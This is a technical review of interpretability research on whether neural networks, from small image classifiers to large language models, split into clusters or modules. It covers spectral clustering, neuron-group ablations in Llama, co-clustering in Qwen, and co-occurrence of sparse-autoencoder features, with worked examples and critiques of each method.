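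The results partly support this idea. After pruning, networks for the "diff" task had an average cut 0.72 below that of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the "same" task. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the gap was 0.41 for "diff" and 0.35 for "same", and the "diff" networks had the higher absolute cut. For convolutional networks, which respond to a pattern wherever it appears, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels instead. Only 4 of 20 measurements of "diff" networks gave a lower cut than all the shuffles, and none of the 20 for "same" networks did.

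Another experiment by Filan and colleagues went against the related idea that clusters form to handle different kinds of input. They trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and images of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If digits and lines had used separate clusters, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either dataset alone. Instead, their cuts fell between those of the networks trained only on digits and those trained only on lines.

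The result that most challenges reading clusters as meaningful parts comes from networks trained on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't learn the labels, and none of 20 networks beat its shuffles after pruning. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten beat every shuffle. Their average cut was 8.75, close to the 8.88 of comparable networks trained on real digits. This shows that clusterability comes from learning and not automatically from the training procedure. But the random task has no strokes, shapes or other sub-tasks to split between clusters. The networks may have stored different images in different clusters, but a low cut evidently doesn't require parts that a person could describe.

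### Whether the clusters do anything

The cut depends only on weights, so it doesn't show what the clusters do. Hod, Filan and colleagues investigated this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using MLPs, small convolutional networks, VGGs and a ResNet. They weighted the edges by either absolute network weights or squared correlations between activations, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They used 16 clusters for most networks and 32 for the ImageNet models. They then split each network-wide cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

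A group's importance is the test accuracy that the network loses when one disconnects the group. Coherence is the extent to which its neurons respond to the same thing, and Hod and colleagues measured it in three ways:

- how unevenly the loss of accuracy falls on the different classes when one removes the group
- how strongly a single image, optimised for the purpose, can drive all of the group's neurons
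- how confidently the network assigns that image to one class

To combine the results, they ranked each piece among its 19 random groups and converted the rank into a percentile p, which ranges from 0.025 if the piece is more important than all 19 to 0.975 if it is less important than all of them. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over all pieces. It would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups. A piece that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum and one that ranks last adds 0.03, so the statistic responds mostly to pieces near the top.

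They also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the importance of a piece and μ is the mean importance of its random groups. The measure is 1 when x and μ are equal, 0 when removing the piece does not reduce accuracy, and at most 2.

For VGG on CIFAR-10, with weights as edges and network-wide clusters, the Fisher statistic was 1.50, well above chance, but the effect measure was only 0.68. This can happen when a few pieces are very important but most do not matter. Suppose that a network has 20 pieces, eight of which are 5.7 times as important as their random groups, and that removing any of the other 12 has no effect. The Fisher statistic is then (8 × 3.69 + 12 × 0.03)/20 = 1.49 and the effect measure is 0.68. The real distribution may differ, but an effect measure of 0.68 is only possible if at least about a third of the pieces were less important than an average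 random group.

Other results showed the same pattern. The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly high in 19 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven of them. Four of those seven were for VGG-16, an ImageNet model, where the typical cluster was more important than a random group. Hod and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve a closer look, which is reasonable given these results.

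Clusters were coherent for input patterns but not for classes. A single image could activate the clusters unusually strongly in 15 of 20 combinations, but in none of the four for small convolutional networks. In every combination tested, removing a typical cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group. VGG on CIFAR-10 was a partial exception when the clusters were weight-based and network-wide. The Fisher statistic for unevenness between classes was 2.12, but the effect measure was 0.41, so a few clusters were unusually important for particular classes while most were less so than random groups.

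Some of the coherence follows from the method. If the edges are correlations between activations, the neurons in a cluster tend to respond together, so one image can drive them all. This doesn't explain the results for VGG-16 and VGG-19, where clusters built only from weights were also coherent. In networks trained on the halves data, almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one side of the image, a role that a person can recognise.

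Near-copies of a neuron are another possible explanation, since a group of them would be both coherent and costly to remove. Hod and colleagues trained VGGs without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer copies. The effect measure for importance rose from between 0.68 and 0.96 to between 0.99 and 1.05, so copying probably isn't the whole explanation. (The paper prints these same figures again as the coherence results for the unregularised networks, apparently by mistake, so they can't settle the question for coherence.)

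### Training networks to form clusters

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, one can try to strengthen them. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the training loss, since low eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to divide. Training by gradient descent requires the derivative of each eigenvalue with respect to each weight. For the eigenvector f of Lf = λDf, scaled so that f'Df = 1, the derivative with respect to an edge is

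∂λ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²).

For the two joined triangles, the derivative of the second eigenvalue is about 0.12 with respect to the weight of the edge joining them, −0.04 for the edge between nodes 1 and 2, and −0.01 for the edge between nodes 1 and 3. Lowering the eigenvalue therefore weakens the connection between the groups and strengthens the connections inside them. Rescaling neurons in a ReLU network could also change the eigenvalues without changing what the network computes, so Filan and colleagues fixed the scale of each neuron's incoming weights.

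They tried the penalty on small MLPs that classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with ten networks per setting:

| Penalty | Pruning | Cut | Average cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

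The penalty always lowered the cut. But without pruning, the penalised networks were less clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights, so the penalty seems to have changed the distribution of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, the penalty improved relative clusterability but lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

A method that needs less computation worked better in MLPs. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. Before training, they multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training on MNIST and pruning, the cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, and accuracy didn't fall. The final clusters probably follow the tags. If so, a network can learn to recognise digits even when its neurons are grouped at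 random. A milder version had much less effect in convolutional networks.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, took this further by choosing the clusters themselves. They defined a layer's clusterability as the share of its squared weights that lie inside clusters:

C = Σ_inside Wᵢⱼ² / Σ_all Wᵢⱼ².

With two equal clusters, C is 0.5 by chance, and spectral clustering of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave a C of only about 0.6. The researchers then divided a layer's neurons into four equal blocks in numbered order and rewarded high C during training. A small transformer could solve modular addition perfectly with every component completely clustered.

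To test whether the blocks specialised, Golechha and colleagues switched off one block at a time, and then all blocks but one. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. The blocks of a network trained without the penalty also specialised in classes, so the truck result does not show that the penalty created a module. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

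The penalty made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 label, the researchers removed every connection that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's. The penalty acts on only 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections can't account for the difference, and the network must have reorganised the rest of its computation. An earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), also reported smaller circuits, as well as separate ones for different labels. Smaller circuits give researchers less to analyse even if the clusters have no describable function, though so far this evidence comes from small image classifiers.

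*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) trains networks to specialise, using a loss that rewards similar neurons for images of the same class, different neurons for different classes, and few neurons overall. Because this loss encourages single-class modules, finding them is not evidence of how ordinary networks are organised.

Even specialised modules may not work separately. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026) made modules compete during training and found that they specialised under both sparse and dense training. Each module could be used alone after sparse training, but densely trained modules had adapted to each other and relied on one another's contributions, so a researcher who studied one in isolation would miss part of how it works.

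## Groups of neurons in language models

Researchers retrained small image classifiers hundreds of times, but doing the same with a language model would take far too much compute. Studies of language models usually group the neurons of one trained model and then perturb the groups. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), an early example, divided neurons into "experts" and reported that neurons specialised in the same function tend to be in the same expert. Perturbing such an expert significantly affected its function. The division into experts also stabilised early in training, before the roles of individual neurons did.

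In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), masking groups that made up less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons did more harm than masking a random 15%. In two larger models, masking the critical groups left the models barely able to write coherent text, but these groups may simply contain neurons that the models need for everything. Masking random neurons is also a weak baseline, because most neurons matter little on any given prompt.

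### Finding the groups

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without choosing a task first, whereas Feucht and colleagues started from arithmetic questions. Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text, and they added a smaller set for behaviours such as writing code. On each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by activation times gradient and kept the top five in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They left out the last two layers, where even a single prediction seems to depend on many neurons. An average neuron would be kept on about one prompt in 2,900.

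The attribution score finds many of the right neurons but not all. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their average score on addition questions, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a more resource-intensive method. Forty neurons chosen at random would probably include none of the 28. The other 11 addition neurons were missing from the top 40, and the grouping can't recover neurons that the attribution step misses.

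Shilov and colleagues then connected pairs of neurons that appeared on the list together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, using the z-score as the edge weight. They ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six values of its resolution parameter γ, from 32 to 1,024. In an optimal division under this model, the average edge weight over all pairs in a group is at least γ. With ten million prompts, a z-score of 32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, and one of 1,024 to about 0.32. The coarser groups, found at low γ, can therefore contain neurons that are only loosely associated.

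Finally, they pooled the groups from all six runs and kept those with at most 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts, to exclude neurons that are necessary for nearly everything the model does.

### Testing for necessity and sufficiency

All of their tests compare the model's prediction before and after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the intervention, the divergence is

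D(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)).

Suppose the model originally gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "orange" 0.1, and the intervention changes both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the measure isn't symmetric. It weights each token by its original probability, so it mainly penalises interventions that lower the probability of tokens that were originally likely.

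Shilov and colleagues applied three tests to each group on each prompt, within a chosen set of layers:

- **Necessity:** switching off the group's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** switching off the group as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

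If the model is originally certain of one token, the divergence is −ln q, where q is that token's new probability. Removing a necessary group then cuts this probability to 0.50 or less, while keeping only a sufficient group leaves it at 0.82 or more. The third test makes sufficiency meaningful, because in layers that the prediction doesn't need, keeping any group would preserve the prediction. It also excludes groups that matter only because they cancel out other neurons in the same layers.

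Necessity and sufficiency can identify different parts of one mechanism. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head in one layer and a neuron in the next. Corrupting either component breaks the completion, so both are necessary. But copying only the neuron's normal activation into a run on a different prompt restores "Prize". That activation already contains what the head contributed, so the neuron is sufficient by itself and the head isn't.

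The sufficiency test on Llama has a similar limit because it leaves attention and the MLPs outside the tested layers working. A group that passes can replace the other MLP neurons in the tested layers, but it may depend on a good deal of computation elsewhere.

### The six "an" neurons

The "an" group passes these tests very selectively. The full group passed on 20,339 held-out prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". To see how often it works when it should, Shilov and colleagues chose the 8,000 prompts for their ablations without regard to whether the group had passed on them. These are the results for its six neurons in layers 2 to 14:

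| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Switch off everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's original probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is most of that probability. Measured by median divergence, turning off only the six neurons disrupted predictions more than turning off almost everything in the six layers. The other neurons in those layers probably favour words that don't fit "an" when the six aren't there to counteract them. A few predictions hardly changed when the six were off, such as "example" after "to give you an", which the model can presumably complete as a stock phrase.

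*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a switched-off neuron, since it may not be neutral for the model. A common alternative is to substitute the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs. Zeroing neurons could make them look more necessary than they are by putting the model into a state it never normally enters. That seems unlikely to explain this case, because zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing makes the sufficiency test harder to pass, because about 86,000 neurons are set to zero, and the model still makes the same prediction.

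The six neurons contribute unequally. When Shilov and colleagues kept only some of the six and left the rest of those layers off, the layer 14 neuron alone reduced the mean divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Adding the layer 5 neuron reduced it to 0.07, about the same as with all six. But the layer 14 neuron is replaceable, since the divergence fell to about 0.2 with the neurons in layers 5 and 12 instead. Removing the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons from the full group raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the layer 12 neuron raised it to 2.20.

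Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in a simplified model that redundancy can make the two kinds of evidence disagree. When several components each carry enough signal to change an output, copying in any one of them changes it, but removing any one does not. The "an" neurons come close to this. The group looks more like a set of partial substitutes than a set of parts with different functions. Shilov and colleagues expect other groups to be circuits whose neurons perform successive steps, but passing the three tests doesn't show which kind a group is.

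### What the other groups do

Thousands of other groups passed on at least some prompts. Nine neurons in nine layers determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". When they are turned off, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". A group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication. The model correctly completes "799 = 17 x" with 47, but answers 43 when the group is turned off. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fractions". Turning them off raises the word's probability on one prompt from 0.21 to 0.74.

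To get an overview, Shilov and colleagues asked a language model to classify 5,281 groups from the run with γ = 256, each of which had passed on at least ten held-out prompts:

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | "each" before "other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | holding down "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
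| Formatting | closing a bracket | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | finishing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

They warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad, but the general pattern is plausible. Most groups handle a particular word or phrase, while the few grammar groups apply to many prompts. Retrieval and computation, the behaviours people might most want to understand, account for 2.9% of the explained prompts. All the groups at this setting explain under 6% of held-out prompts, so retrieval and computation groups explain less than 0.2% of all held-out prompts.

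Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve a few neurons for computations that are frequent and need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from other functions. They didn't test this idea, and they point out that frequent behaviours are easier for their method to find, which could produce the same pattern.

### How many prompts the groups explain

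Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if one group passes all three tests in at least one layer, so an explained prompt may have only one of the model's 32 MLP layers accounted for, although most have several. By this standard, the pooled groups explain 10.3% of held-out prompts. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single group must pass across at least four layers together, and to 3.3% if it must pass across twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons explain 6.7%.

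The groups don't seem to be overfitted to the prompts that produced them. Coverage was 10.2% on those prompts and 10.3% on new ones. Coverage depends much more on the choice of resolution. The best single value, γ = 256, explained 5.7% of held-out prompts, and the best pair explained 8.1%. Going from six values to fourteen added less than 0.1 percentage points.

With so many groups, some will pass by luck, especially since each group is tested on different stretches of the layers it occupies and so has several chances on each prompt. The shuffled groups are used to estimate the effect of luck. Shilov and colleagues describe the result as a random baseline of 3%, compared with 10.3% for the real groups.

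The 10.3% comes from groups built on ten million prompts, while the baseline comes from the smaller run that compared attribution scores, which Shilov and colleagues evaluated on 852,263 prompts with up to 10,000 groups. The real groups explained 9.94% in that run, so on a fair comparison, correct grouping still more than triples coverage.

This baseline is much harder to beat than random neurons because the shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons as the real ones, just grouped differently. Some shuffled groups probably pass because one neuron is so important on a prompt that the others in its group hardly matter, as with the layer 23 neuron that is essential to the name-copying group. The difference of seven percentage points is therefore good evidence that the grouping itself captures something about how Llama computes.

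### What the method can miss

The remaining 90% of prompts may involve computations spread over too many neurons for any small group to explain, but the result would look the same if the method had failed to find the relevant groups. Shilov and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to both the resolution and the data used to build the graph. If a behaviour is rare in those data, its neurons may not appear together often enough to be joined by an edge.

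They also scored and switched off neurons only at the last token. To answer "2+5=", a model might use some neurons to process the 2 and the 5 where they appear and others to add them at the equals sign. The method could find the second set but not its connection to the first.

Pooling the six runs only partly overcomes Leiden's limit of one group per neuron. A neuron can be grouped with different neurons at different resolutions, but it still belongs to only one group at each resolution.

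### Grouping neurons and prompts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for much larger groups, dividing all of a model's neurons into 5 to 20 groups. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 8,400 prompts, with 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 prompts to find the groups and held back the other 1,400.

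They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a prompt, then standardised each neuron's values so that neurons with different ranges were comparable. This gives a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Their algorithm, IterD, sorts the neurons and prompts into K pairs, each with a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of prompts Sₖ. It starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the pair that most improves the score, does the same for each prompt, and repeats until nothing moves.

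The score is ξ × B. Here ξ is the average activation of neurons on the prompts in their own pair, and B is the harmonic mean of the pairs' sizes:

B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|).

B strongly favours groups of equal size. With 100 neurons, 100 prompts and two pairs, an even split gives B = 2,500. If one pair has 90 neurons and 90 prompts and the other has 10 of each, B falls to 198. The uneven split would need an average activation about 13 times higher to get the same score, even if the model really had one large part and one small one.

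Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the category of the held-back prompts from the average activation of each group. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups were:

| Method | ξ | B (millions) | ξ × B (millions) | Accuracy at predicting category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
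| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |

IterD's ξ × B score is about 19 times higher than spectral clustering's, but IterD searches for divisions with a high ξ × B, while spectral clustering optimises something else. The comparison shows that IterD is good at maximising the score Yu and colleagues designed. It does not show whether a high score identifies real parts of the model. Most of the gap comes from B, which is nearly 11 times higher, while ξ is less than twice as high.

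Predicting categories is a better test because the score doesn't use the category labels. IterD still has the highest accuracy, but by only two percentage points. Among the other methods, the score seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. Spectral co-clustering, for example, has the second-highest score and the second-lowest accuracy.

Even perfect prediction would show only that the groups respond differently to different kinds of prompt. A group's activity can indicate that the prompt contains code even if those neurons don't help the model write code. Yu and colleagues didn't switch any groups off. They also didn't run IterD on shuffled activations, which would show how high the score gets when there are no groups to find.

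Yu and colleagues asked a language model to describe the prompts that activate each group most strongly, and concluded that all the groups correspond to interpretable functions. Some descriptions fit a skill, such as algorithmic programming, while others better fit a type of input, such as short questions, text in languages other than English, or instructions to play a role. They also describe a hierarchy, since one writing group at K = 10 is replaced by groups for creative, formal and professional writing at K = 20. Dividing almost any varied collection of prompts more finely would produce narrower topics, so this is weak evidence that the neurons themselves form a hierarchy.

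### Groups of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used even larger nodes in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. Each node is a whole weight matrix, such as one of the three in an MLP or one of the four in an attention layer. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a related model.

To build the edges, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills each question in 174 multiple-choice sets required. They then pruned the model separately for each set, removing the weights that seemed least important for those questions, and recorded what share of each matrix survived. Combining these shares with the skill labels gives each matrix a skill profile. The strength of the edge between two matrices is the dot product of their profiles, so it is high when both matrices keep many weights for questions that involve the same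 skills. A second graph connects skills that rely on the same matrices.

Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain 100 times on the matrices and combined the results. The resulting communities of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills. They also compared the communities in the graph of skills with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The agreement, measured by an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, stayed between roughly −0.05 and 0.08. This mismatch is between the categories and the communities of skills, so it involves the communities of matrices only indirectly.

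This result is hard to interpret. The 53 skills include sustained attention and echoic memory (memory for sounds just heard), and it's unclear what it means for a language model to need them to answer a multiple-choice question. If ChatGPT's labels were poor, the graph wouldn't match the categories however the model was organised. A model could also have distinct parts that don't match divisions devised for people.

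In a further experiment, Bhandari and colleagues matched each community of matrices to question sets with a similar mixture of skills, then fine-tuned only that community on those questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned a random set of matrices of the same size, and also all the matrices. The matched communities' weights changed most, but accuracy was not significantly different from when they fine-tuned the random sets. Fine-tuning all the matrices produced the highest accuracy.

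Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these models store skills in a distributed way. However, their random sets were not very random, because they replaced each matrix with one of the same type, one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the random sets should perform like the communities even when the communities are meaningful. Fine-tuning also measures how well a component can learn a task, which it may do easily without having performed the task before.

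### Why the three pictures differ

Shilov and colleagues found small groups with precise jobs, Yu and colleagues found a few large modules organised by topic, and Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that matching a component to a skill helps. These results come from different models, but the methods alone could account for much of the disagreement:

| | Shilov and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
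|---|---|---|---|
| Node | one neuron | one neuron, sorted together with prompts | one weight matrix |
| What links two nodes | both affect the next token on the same prompts | both are active on the same prompts | both keep weights for the same skills |
| Size of groups | at most 128 neurons | a fifth to a twentieth of the model, on average | several whole matrices |
| Main test | switching neurons off | predicting a prompt's category | fine-tuning |

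The other two methods would hardly detect the "an" neurons. Yu and colleagues average activations over a whole prompt, so a neuron that matters at one word would probably be grouped with whichever topic it is slightly more active on. In a graph whose nodes are weight matrices, each of the six neurons makes up a small part of three matrices in its layer, so the group would be spread across 18 nodes that also contain tens of thousands of other neurons.

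A coding module with tens of thousands of neurons would exceed the limit of 128, so Shilov and colleagues would see at most fragments of it, such as a group that closes brackets. Their results therefore don't rule out large modules, and the finding that fine-tuning didn't favour particular matrices doesn't count against small groups. A more direct test for large modules would be to switch off one of the Qwen modules and measure whether coding suffers more than translation, provided that the comparison groups contained neurons of similar overall importance.

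## Groups of features and circuits in language models

Many SAE features have a readable description, so a group of features is easier to judge than a group of neurons. Researchers have looked for such groups at different scales, from clusters that divide a whole SAE in two to the few features behind a single answer.

### Lobes of co-occurring features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report the largest groups in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 50,000 documents and used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12. They divided each document into at most four blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active in the same block. An edge in this graph therefore means two features tend to be active in the same passages, though not necessarily on the same word.

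They tried five formulas for turning these counts into edge weights. The best was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on–off records:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b)).

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one. The two features appear in a and b of the N blocks. If two features each appear in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 50, φ is 0.44. If they share only the 10 blocks expected by chance, φ is 0. Another of the five formulas, the simple matching coefficient, also counts the blocks where both features are absent. It gives 0.90 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so it makes almost any two rare features look similar.

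Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering to the matrix of edge weights and called the clusters "lobes", by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one contained features active on code and mathematics, and the other contained features active on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

These lobes closely resemble topics, as one would expect from counting features that appear in the same passages. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared a graph method with simpler ones on 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small. They represented each feature by a graph of the tokens found near its strongest activations, clustered the features by the similarity of their graphs, and measured how often the features in a cluster had the same type of token,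 such as letters or symbols. Clustering by graph scored 0.760, while clustering by token counts scored 0.854. Clustering by the features' directions scored 0.754, apparently because symbols were the most common type in every cluster. If so, putting all the features in one cluster would give the same score, and the graphs improved on that by less than one percentage point overall. The graphs did separate some groups of alphabetic features that the directions missed.

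### Why co-occurring features point in similar directions

*The Geometry of Concepts* also tests whether the lobes, which were defined without using the features' directions, are related to those directions. Li and colleagues clustered the same features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features it had not seen.

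As baselines, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters and, for the classifier, replaced the directions with random ones. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, which rules out chance. However, with this many features, even modest agreement is highly statistically significant. For example, with two equal lobes and 16,384 features, two clusterings that agreed on about 64% of the features would be 954 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance.

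Neither baseline involves training another SAE, so neither shows whether co-occurring features are close together because of the language model or because of the SAE. SAE training could plausibly move them closer. Suppose the model represents "dog" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for animals in general and one for dogs. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both features to be active, with a total activation of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the SAE learns a dog feature that already contains the animal direction, and its animal feature stays off for dogs.

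This is known as feature absorption. The SAE's dog and animal features have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the model's two directions have a similarity of 0. Dogs and other animals often appear in the same passage, so the two features would also co-occur in 256-token blocks. Absorption could therefore produce some of the agreement that Li and colleagues found. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to worry about co-occurrence, identifying a critical level above which its SAE training algorithm no longer recovers all the features correctly.

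The model probably also contributes to the agreement between feature directions and co-occurrence. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions co-occur more strongly in layer 12 than in layer 0, which would be hard to explain if the sparsity penalty were the only cause, although the two layers' features differ in other ways. Related concepts, such as the days of the week, can also form orderly arrangements in a model's activations before an SAE is trained on them. One could separate the two causes by creating artificial features with random directions but the co-occurrence statistics of real text, training an SAE on their sums, and measuring how closely the similarity of the learned directions matches co-occurrence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why the structure forms.

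### Splitting, absorption and curved families

Absorption also changes the co-activation graph. If two features must be active on the same token to be connected, the dog and animal features will have no edge between them. If they only need to be active in the same passage, they may have a strong one. The researcher's choice of window can therefore determine whether a general feature is grouped with its special cases.

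Feature splitting in a larger SAE also weakens edges. Suppose features A and B each appear in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 80, so φ is 0.78. A larger SAE splits A into four features that each appear in 25 blocks, with no two in the same block. If each shares 20 blocks with B, its φ with B is 0.37, and φ between any two of the four is −0.03. The language model hasn't changed, but one strong edge has become four weaker ones, and no positive edge connects the pieces of A.

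Curved families of features are harder to deal with. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B represents many continuous concepts along curves or surfaces, including weekdays, ages, temperatures, years and colours. When they moved the model's activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, its predictions changed smoothly, so the model evidently uses these curves and surfaces.

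An SAE feature is a single straight direction, so it takes several to cover a curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can arrange them. A few features can be active together at every point on the curve, which gives them strong positive edges. Each feature can instead cover its own stretch, so that features for neighbouring stretches are rarely active together. Many redundant features can also overlap irregularly, which produces a mixture of positive and negative relations. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed this third pattern. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

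To find such families without knowing them in advance, they used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. If sᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not, the model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between two features after allowing for all the others. For two features on their own, J = ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀/p₁₀p₀₁), where p₁₁ is the probability that both are active and the other terms follow the same pattern. J is zero if the features are independent, positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Bhalla and colleagues group features whose coupling is strongly positive or strongly negative, so features that are never active together can still belong to the same group.

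This worked on artificial data in which they had planted 48 curves and surfaces. On Llama, they compared five edge measures using the top three features for each of three families (colours, days and temperatures). Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active given that another is) separated the families most clearly, while correlation and the similarity of directions did not. The test used only nine features, but it suggests that co-occurrence and geometry may agree for broad topics and disagree for fine-grained families.

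Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect for rare features. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 5,000 should coincide by chance about three times in 75 million tokens, so even in that much text there is a 5% chance of seeing no coincidences. Bhalla and colleagues say that recovering families from a finished SAE is possible but unreliable, and they would prefer methods that look for curves and surfaces from the start.

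### Components from a few prompts

Spectral clustering isn't always necessary. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each prompt, using SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each token, they kept the five most active features in each layer. They joined features in adjacent layers if the correlation of their activations across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9. They then removed every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. This left disconnected pieces, which they called components. Spectral clustering with the right number of groups would return the same components.

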